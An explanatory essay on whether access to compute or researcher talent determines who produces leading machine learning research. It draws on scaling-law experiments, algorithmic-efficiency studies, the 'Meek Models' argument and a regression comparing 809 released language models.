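# Does compute or talent decide who produces leading machine learning research?

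## The claim and what would count as evidence

Machine learning programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training them takes compute, or processing power, and the amount used has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). Large companies can afford far more compute than universities can. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) named the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide". Researchers still disagree about whether this gap or the talent of the people on either side of it decides who does leading work.

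In June 2026, three professors stated the main positions in a short exchange. Yi Ma, of the University of Hong Kong, said that academia should work on ideas that money cannot buy. Mengdi Wang, of Princeton, answered that research without compute had become impossible. Pasquale Minervini, of Edinburgh, pointed to an award-winning paper of his whose experiments had run overnight on one GPU, the kind of chip that most machine learning runs on.

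*Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2021, one of the field's main conferences, according to Minervini's profile at Underline, a site for conference talks. The paper is about knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as a film and the city where it was shot. Many links are missing, and rival methods dealt with this by training on millions of generated questions that each chained several links together. Arakelyan and colleagues trained a model only to predict single missing links, then combined its predictions with a fixed arithmetic rule to answer the longer questions. On one graph this took about 960,000 training examples where the rivals used 65 million, and accuracy across the graphs rose by 8 to 40 per cent in relative terms. In the acknowledgements, they thank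 NVIDIA, the chip maker, for donating GPUs.

This is a good counterexample to a literal reading of "impossible" for one subfield in 2020. That subfield was still open to people with little hardware in 2025, when *Exploring the Paradigm Shift from Grounding to Skolemization for Complex Query Answering*, a paper on the same problem, reported that all its experiments ran on a single RTX 3090, a desktop card. But the example doesn't apply to research on how very large language models behave during training. Wang and Minervini may both be right about the research each had in mind.

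### Compute, talent and efficiency

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many multiplications at once. Engineers built it to draw images, but it also suits neural networks, whose training consists largely of such multiplications. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measure the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. In 2024 an RTX 3090 GPU cost about $1,300 and peaked at 70 trillion FLOP per second, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). An A100, a GPU made for data centres, cost $19,000 and peaked at 310 trillion.

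Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula that turns a job's size into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for ordinary training. The H100, a newer chip, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 30 per cent utilisation, one H100 would take 39 days to run a job of 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost about $1,900 at two dollars an hour. Eight chips would finish in five days for the same money, provided the work divides cleanly among them.

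Researchers use compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas, either before that run or apart from it. Inference compute runs a finished model, either to answer customers or to do research as an automated agent. Public discussion of what a model "cost" usually concerns the final run, which by Denain and Wu's estimates accounted for only about 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending at three AI companies. Experiment compute probably matters most in deciding who does good research, because it limits how many ideas a person can test and at what scale.

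Talent here means the skill, judgement and knowledge of researchers, not their number. It covers choosing a problem, guessing which experiment is worth running and getting a difficult run to work. Nobody measures it directly, so studies use proxies such as earlier citations, salary or employer.

A method is twice as algorithmically efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with half the training compute. Improving this efficiency is the most direct way for talent to make up for a lack of chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, describes labs with little compute trying to out-think richer rivals this way. But the article also points out that a lab often has to use a lot of compute to learn whether a clever method still works at large scale.

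Good engineering can save GPU time without changing the method. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four A100 GPUs and estimated from those how long the full run would take. The estimate fell from 41 days with default settings to 18 days with the best combination of settings they found, using the same training recipe.

### The scale of the gap

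In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for a single experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for some days at a time. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth and social media, so this figure is a rough guide. The team also estimated that four A100 GPUs would need 18 days to train a one-billion-parameter model and 170 days to train one with 6.9 billion parameters.

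Estimates of companies' compute use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one unit as the peak performance of one H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million units at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five frontier labs in the comparison, had about 615,000. The largest single data centre in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000, and Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

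The typical academic allocation of four A100s comes to about 1.25 H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's fleet was some 1.4 million times as large. That ratio overstates the gap between individuals, because about half of OpenAI's compute served customers and many researchers shared the rest. If, for illustration, 3,000 people had split the research half evenly, each would have had about 290 H100-equivalents, more than 200 times what the typical academic had.

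### Four claims that sound alike

People who say that compute matters more than ability may mean any of four things:

- Compute is necessary for some kinds of research.
- Compute predicts who succeeds.
- Another unit of compute adds more than another unit of talent.
- At equal compute, differences between researchers are small.

Whether research needs compute, whether compute predicts who succeeds, and whether more compute would improve the work are separate questions. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, each have a project that needs eight GPUs and would gain nothing from more. Ana has eight and Ben has eighty, but Ana does better work because she is more skilled. Compute is necessary here but does not predict who succeeds. Now suppose GPUs make no difference to the work, and the university gives Ana its big cluster because of her earlier papers. Compute then predicts success, although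 another GPU would not help either of them.

Next, suppose output equals skill multiplied by the number of GPUs. Ana has a skill of 3, Ben has a skill of 1, and each has two GPUs, so Ana produces 6 and Ben produces 2. The difference at equal compute is large, but one more GPU would raise Ana's output by 3, while one more unit of skill would raise it by only 2. Finally, suppose Ana and Ben are equally skilled and prove theorems on paper. Their results hardly differ at equal compute, even though their work needs no compute.

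In the multiplication case, another unit of skill adds 2 for Ben and another GPU adds 1, the reverse of Ana's position. When inputs combine this way, a person gains more from the input they have less of, so "compute or talent?" has no single answer for a whole field.

Comparing units of compute and talent also requires a common measure, and money is the obvious one. Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, an example from a *Nature* essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, which the Berkman Klein Center summarises in *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026). At two dollars an hour each, that sum would rent about 3,600 H100s around the clock for the same period. So at least one company with plenty of chips thought a particular person was worth more to it than that much compute. The offer is weak evidence about researchers in general, since a firm may also pay to keep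 someone away from a competitor.

All four claims concern what researchers achieve, not how much a model improves when it trains on more compute. A lab with ten times the chips can use last year's method to train a larger, better model without any new ideas.

### What counts as impressive

The answer also depends on how research is measured. The most common measure is citations, which record attention and build up slowly, at different rates in different topics. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks each paper against others on the same topic from the same year, and leaves papers from after 2023 out of its citation models. A deeper problem is that papers earn citations by producing things other people can use, and some of those are expensive to make. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. By Besiroglu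 and colleagues' count, the number of papers studying BERT and related models at NeurIPS, another leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Many groups that could not have afforded to train such a model could still study one.

Award committees usually judge research before anyone knows whether the idea will last, and they give so few awards that chance strongly affects who wins. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) uses conference acceptance alongside citations. Acceptance shows only that a paper met the reviewers' standard, and if reviewers ask for larger experiments, meeting it depends partly on compute. All three measures also miss research that companies don't publish, which may include some of their best work.

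Benchmark records can mislead even though they look more objective, as Minervini's subfield shows. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, including Minervini, 2024) re-examined the standard tests, including two of the three graphs in the award-winning paper. The questions were meant to require predicting several missing links. For some types of question, up to 98 per cent required predicting only one, because the other links were already in the training data. Leading methods scored much lower on questions without that shortcut.

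A record also doesn't show what produced it. Khandelwal and colleagues recall that researchers first attributed the gains of CLIP, a well-known image model, to the formula that its training minimised. Three years later, more controlled experiments showed that the formula mattered less than researchers had thought.

Some studies combine several measures. Besiroglu and colleagues count a model as "notable" if it is highly cited, historically important or the best of its time on some task. Where extra compute alone can set a record, a list of notable models will favour whoever has the most compute. Solved problems, such as a proof of an open conjecture, are the hardest outcome to dispute, but they are rare and leave out research whose achievement was to ask a new question.

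### Talent and compute go together

The question is hard to answer mainly because able people move to where the compute is, while funders and employers give compute to people with good records. Communications of the ACM's *Silicon Valley is Pricing Academics out of AI Research* cites both salaries and costly computing power as reasons academics move to companies, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, describes students leaving along with professors. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Schneier on Security), Sanders and Schneier report that, in a model built on nearly seven million papers, young researchers with the most-cited work were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in age as well as success, so success alone accounts for less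 than the full hundredfold difference.

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that university labs typically buy GPUs with grants to individual professors. Grant committees consider applicants' past work. Some academics also use clusters at Google, Meta or NVIDIA through joint projects and internships. A university address on a paper therefore doesn't prove that its authors had little compute.

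If strong researchers are more likely to have large clusters, compute can appear to improve results even when it has no effect. Suppose 100 strong researchers each have a 40 per cent chance of a highly cited paper in a given year, and 100 ordinary ones each have a 10 per cent chance, regardless of compute. If 80 of the strong researchers and 20 of the ordinary ones have large clusters, the success rate is 34 per cent among people with clusters and 16 per cent among the rest.

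The error can also go in the other direction. Chen and colleagues, for example, study only papers that conferences accepted. Their sample leaves out projects that failed for lack of chips, and the low-compute papers in it may have had unusually good ideas. Statistical controls are of limited help because a researcher's earlier citations, the usual proxy for talent, may partly reflect earlier access to compute. Large clusters also need specialist engineers, whom Besiroglu and colleagues say academic groups often lack, so a comparison of firms with universities reflects differences in skills as well as hardware.

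Better evidence comes from cases where compute changes for reasons unrelated to ability. A lottery for cluster time would be ideal, and a rule that cuts off a whole group regardless of ability comes close. Contests on identical hardware show how much skill matters, but only at the amount of compute the organisers chose. Ahmed and Wahed looked for such a change in 2012, when neural networks with many layers succeeded unexpectedly and compute suddenly became more valuable. In 171,394 papers from 57 conferences, they found that large technology firms and universities ranked in the world's top 50 increased their presence afterwards. But people who knew how to train these networks also became more valuable, and rich institutions were well placed to hire them too.

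## Training experiments: what more compute buys

Able researchers tend to work where there is more compute, so the effects of talent and compute are hard to separate. Training experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how much compute each model gets and keeps the rest of the method the same. But these experiments measure how good a model becomes, and applying their results to the quality of a researcher's work takes further argument.

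Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), made the case for compute before these experiments, in a short 2019 essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, until general methods that could use more compute overtook them. The essay relies on this history and gives no figure for how much a given amount of compute improves results. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the relative importance of compute changes over time. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from about 2026.

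### How a scaling-law experiment works

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are. For each prediction, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 10 per cent gives a loss of 2.3, and 50 per cent gives 0.7. Researchers average this over a large body of text.

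In a scaling-law experiment, they train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's final loss and fit a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to models that nobody has trained yet. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The amount of text ranged from 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

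L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for its limited training text. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

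Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. The best split minimizes the sum of two penalties in the model's loss, one for limited model size and one for limited data.

Extending such curves can give accurate predictions at much larger amounts of compute. OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

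### From Kaplan to Chinchilla and after

In the founding study, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent. They advised using most of any additional compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, labs trained many large models on about 300 billion tokens, almost regardless of the models' size.

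Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model and normally falls over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. This made training on less text look less effective than it could be, which biased their recommendation towards larger models.

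To test their advice on how to use compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, was trained on at least four times as much text, and did better on a wide range of tasks. Knowing how to use the compute made a large difference here, but finding out took hundreds of training runs.

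Later studies corrected both teams:

- Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's way of counting parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with the same omission at small scale, they got results close to Kaplan's.
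- In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the researchers copied Kaplan's setup and fixed one thing at a time. The exponent linking the best model size to compute started near 0.88, as in one of Kaplan's fits. It fell to 0.70 once they counted the last layer's compute and to 0.60 once they corrected the opening phase of training. Hoffmann's figure is about 0.50.
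- Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the exponents too coarsely. The new fit has E = 1.82, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. It recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla had, where the printed formula implies about 70.

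Two papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about the constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that leaving out E, as Kaplan's compute formula does, makes the exponents far too small. Constants fitted to one team's data can also mislead when applied to another's. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* refits Hoffmann's formula to a different group's runs. The new constants matched those runs almost perfectly, but they reversed the advice on whether to spend extra compute on a larger model or on more passes through the same text.

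### Diminishing returns

The reducible loss is L − E, the part that better training can remove. When a lab splits its compute C optimally, N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Both penalties then shrink in proportion to 1/C^k, where k = ab/(a+b). With Hoffmann's published exponents, k is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70.

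The table applies the published constants to four budgets, with costs at two dollars per H100-hour and 30 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $1,900 | 0.64 | 2.33 |
| 10²² | $19,000 | 0.45 | 2.14 |
| 10²³ | $190,000 | 0.32 | 2.01 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.9 million | 0.22 | 1.91 |

The first tenfold increase in compute costs an extra $17,000 and lowers the loss by 0.19. The last costs an extra $1.7 million and lowers it by 0.09, so each unit of improvement costs about 200 times as much. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the exponents from Besiroglu's refit, the reducible loss falls somewhat faster, to 0.66 of its previous value with each tenfold increase, but returns still diminish.

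### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a useful skill may affect only a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent has a loss of 4.6 on those tokens. If it learns arithmetic and the probability rises to 90 per cent, the loss on those tokens falls to 0.1, but the average over all text falls by only 0.0045, although the model has gone from failing nearly every sum to getting nine out of ten right. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by about 40 times that amount.

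Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a similar result in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's prediction error was 3.5 per cent lower than Gopher's on web pages, 5 per cent lower on scientific papers and 11 per cent lower on code. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which was more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher's score. The two models also differed in some smaller details of training, so model size and the amount of text may not account for the whole gain.

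Tasks with many steps magnify small improvements further. If a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step task without error 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

How much a fall in loss improves a benchmark score also depends on where the model starts. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) fitted an S-shaped curve relating models' MMLU scores to their estimated loss. As loss falls, scores barely move at first, then climb steeply and finally flatten out near the top. The same amount of extra compute can therefore look decisive or nearly useless when measured by a benchmark.

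### Reinforcement learning and inference

The formulas above describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

There is much less evidence on what extra compute achieves in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Forethought's August 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the question deeply uncertain and says that no study gives a clean scaling curve like those for pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes last, after many other choices about data and training, so its effect is hard to isolate. Its main benefit may also be on problems unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

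Forethought finds suggestive but not conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning needs a strong model to start from. In a hundred tries, a model that solves a problem one time in ten will succeed about ten times, which gives the training something to reinforce, while a model that solves it one time in ten thousand will probably not succeed at all. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. If this holds generally, a group that can afford only a small model will gain less from every idea for reinforcement learning.

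Inference compute matters because reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to such models was worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though the models cost much more to run. The *Meek Models* paper uses a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling one kind of compute makes up for halving the other, which implies that returns to inference compute diminish just as returns to training compute do. This hypothesis simplifies calculation, but it may fail for tasks where longer thinking produces something that a larger model would not.

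### Gains that grow with scale

The extent to which better algorithms can make up for missing compute depends partly on where past gains came from. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language modelling performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to work out how much each invention contributed to this reduction.

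The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes. They took a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains from the modern components also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results suggested that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order while updating a memory, but the combined changes reduced compute only 7.9-fold.

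The team then trained three families of models at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters: modern transformers, transformers without the main improvements made since 2017, and LSTMs. For the modern transformers, ten times the compute multiplied the reducible loss by 0.81. For the older transformers the factor was almost the same, and for the LSTMs it was 0.86. (Hoffmann's 0.70 comes from different text, cut into tokens in a different way.)

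The improvements since 2017 saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every model size, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers saved a larger proportion as models grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The measured slopes imply that this ratio nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, gives a ratio of about 77.

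For the compute levels of 2023, the team extrapolated a total gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of 352 for the switch to transformers, 3.7 for replacing Kaplan's advice with Hoffmann's, and 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88 per cent of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for a decade.

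These totals are rough because the compute level for 2023 is tens of thousands of times beyond the team's largest runs. If the difference between the two slopes were up to a quarter larger or smaller, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. The finding that transformers gain more from scale is firmer than any of the totals. The team may also have understated the role of scale, because it counted mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that put this gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both it rises with compute.

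The ablations didn't cover training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years and compared the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. A single run of that size costs about $19 at two dollars per H100-hour, so a small group can do useful research on data. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, because they have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

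### Whether a small group can see that an idea works

If an idea's benefit grows with compute, small tests may hide it. Suppose a new design is half as compute-efficient as the standard one at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The two designs are equally efficient at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and at 10²² the new one is 32 times as efficient. A researcher whose largest test uses 10¹⁶ FLOP would reasonably drop the idea. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist, but don't identify one. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because a data-filtering method may look excellent in a small test but add little to a large model.

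More compute can also partly replace good judgement. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. With the compute available then, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by an obvious margin. In a small test, a researcher would need to tune both designs well and then judge whether a modest difference was worth pursuing.

Still, researchers without a large cluster can look for a difference in slope by testing an idea at several small sizes. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, an older type of data-centre GPU. That is more than the typical academic allocation of four GPUs, but within reach of many university groups. They had the advantage of already knowing that the transformer was worth careful study. Tuning also mattered a great deal, and an unproven idea has to compete with methods that others have tuned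 for years. Removing dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

A researcher with little compute can sometimes find an idea that works at scale, but needs more skill and is more likely to be wrong. Small tests don't help with a method that has no effect below a certain model size, which may be true of some reinforcement learning.

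### The Meek Models argument

Diminishing returns also give people with small budgets some reason for hope. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that the biggest spenders' lead will eventually shrink. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on a training run every year from 2017, when they estimate that was a leading budget. They assume that, each year, better hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply the value of that compute by 2.8. Both developers get these benefits, but the leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

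The leader pulls ahead at first, but later so little reducible loss remains that a huge budget can remove only a little more of it than a small one. With the paper's constants, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. By 2026 the leader is spending roughly 94,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its loss is only about 0.10 lower. With Kaplan's smaller exponent, the gap would peak about ten years after the start.

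The argument assumes that small and large developers gain equally from new algorithms. All three authors also worked on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which suggests that large developers gain more. Estimates from 2026 differ on how fast small developers have progressed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the assumed 2.8. Patel and Han measured only 1.57-fold a year for data and recipes together, on benchmarks and at a scale not far below the meek developer's starting point. At that rate, the gap would still close, but the meek developer's reducible loss would take 5.7 years to halve instead of 3.3.

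A second assumption is that a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. A gap of 0.10 is more than 20 times the change in the arithmetic example, so two models that far apart could differ in several important skills. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson accept that small differences can decide a contest between rivals, and calculate that leaders keep their advantage for longer on tasks with several steps. They also assume that every model learns from the same fixed body of text. They are unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and for training on text that models generate themselves, both of which have become much more important since they wrote.

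The record so far is mixed. The *Meek Models* paper finds that cheap commercial models were catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when the paper uses the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap is constant or growing. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that among major developers the compute needed for a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Small compute budgets can now reach scores that once required large ones, but the best models have also improved, and these data end too early to show whether their lead has begun to shrink.

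The outlook is better for researchers who only need to run models. *Meek Models* assumes that the size of model a fixed budget can run grows ninefold a year, a rate based on the slowest of several price trends. On that assumption, a person with a small budget catches up with the leaders much sooner by running models than by training them. This helps researchers who study how finished models behave or build tools on top of them, but it does little for those who need a large run to test an idea about pretraining.

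## Comparing released models: compute against company know-how

Training experiments keep the method fixed, so they can't show how much better methods, or the people who find them, matter. Comparing finished models from many companies is one way to find out. If two companies use the same amount of training compute and one gets a better model, something else made the difference.

Mertens and colleagues compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading companies are ahead because they use more compute or because they have a "secret sauce", meaning private know-how that gets more out of the same compute.

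### The data and the regression

Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the model-sharing site Hugging Face ran until March 2025. It covered only models that anyone can download, so the team added closed ones such as GPT-4.5 from other lists. They measured performance by MMLU-Pro scores, rescaled so that random guessing scores zero, and calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They left out reasoning models because the data don't include how much compute these models use while answering.

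They then fitted this equation:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

In this equation, y is a model's score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds. A score of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and 90 per cent has log-odds of 2.2. C is training compute, so b is the gain in log-odds from ten times the compute. The period term has three possible values, depending on the model's release date, and measures progress that all developers share. The developer term measures how much better or worse a company's models do than their compute and date would predict. Ten major companies each have their own value, and the team sorted the rest into small, medium and large. The residual is the part of a model's log-odds that the other terms don't explain.

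The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. Ten times the compute raises them to 2.2 to 1, which is a score of 69 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises the score to 83 per cent. A model that starts at 90 per cent reaches only 95 per cent with ten times the compute.

We can use the same number, 0.79, to convert the other terms into compute. Given the same compute and developer, models from the last period have log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, so shared progress was worth about 7.5 times the compute. By the same calculation, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much.

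### What accounts for the differences between models

The equation accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in log-odds across the 809 models. The team divided this among compute, period and developer using a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for splitting credit among players who achieve something together.

The effects of compute and developers are hard to separate because big companies also use more compute. Suppose compute alone accounts for 40 per cent of the variation, developers alone for 30 per cent, and both together for 50 per cent. Counting compute first attributes 40 percentage points to compute and the remaining 10 to developers, while counting developers first attributes 30 to developers and 20 to compute. The Shapley method averages the results over every possible order, so here it attributes 30 points to compute and 20 to developers.

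In the full sample, compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation, company effects and shared progress together account for about 21 per cent, and the other 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Among the major developers alone, compute's share rises to 45 per cent. Depending on the sample, company effects account for 14 to 34 per cent of the variation and shared progress for 3 to 10 per cent.

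Models from the same company differ surprisingly widely in efficiency. After removing the effects of compute, period and developer, the team found that a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. If the less efficient model scored 50 per cent, the other would score about 78 per cent with the same compute. Some of this gap may come from skill or luck. Some of it probably arises because a company that tunes a model for one specialised job may not mind if it does worse on a general exam.

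### Why compute's share is higher at the frontier

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. This figure comes from a separate calculation on two models, rather than from the comparison of hundreds. The team took the top scorers of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and added up the terms of the equation for each. Compute made up 77 per cent of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

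The table breaks down the change between those two models, in log-odds. It also breaks down the change between two small models, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which both score just over 15 per cent although Minitron's listed compute is one-fiftieth of Flan-UL2's. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Flan-UL2 (17%) to Minitron 4B (18%) |
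|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

A factor can matter a great deal to a score without explaining why two scores differ. If two companies each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and one scores five points higher, compute explains none of the difference, even though both models needed it to perform well. The full sample contains many such cases. 770 of the entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are versions of only 211 base models, and the team gave each version the compute of its base. Compute therefore can't explain any difference between versions of the same base in the analysis.

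The frontier result also depends on how quickly companies increased their spending on compute. By the study's figures, the compute behind the top model rose 5,000-fold, which equals 3.7 tenfold increases, each worth 0.79. Shared progress, at 7.5-fold, was worth less than one tenfold increase in compute. If the top model's compute had risen only tenfold, it would have contributed about as much as shared progress, even though each unit of compute would have been just as useful.

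A percentage share of a single model's score also depends on the starting point it is measured from. Judging by the published coefficients, the 77 and 88 per cent figures fit a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny training run. A starting point of 10²² FLOP would give 52 and 81 per cent. The change in score from one model to another doesn't depend on a starting point, so the table is better evidence than the headline figure.

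### Uncertain compute figures

The table still depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't published. For closed models, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates in *Models Table*, a list on the website LifeArchitect.ai, and put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

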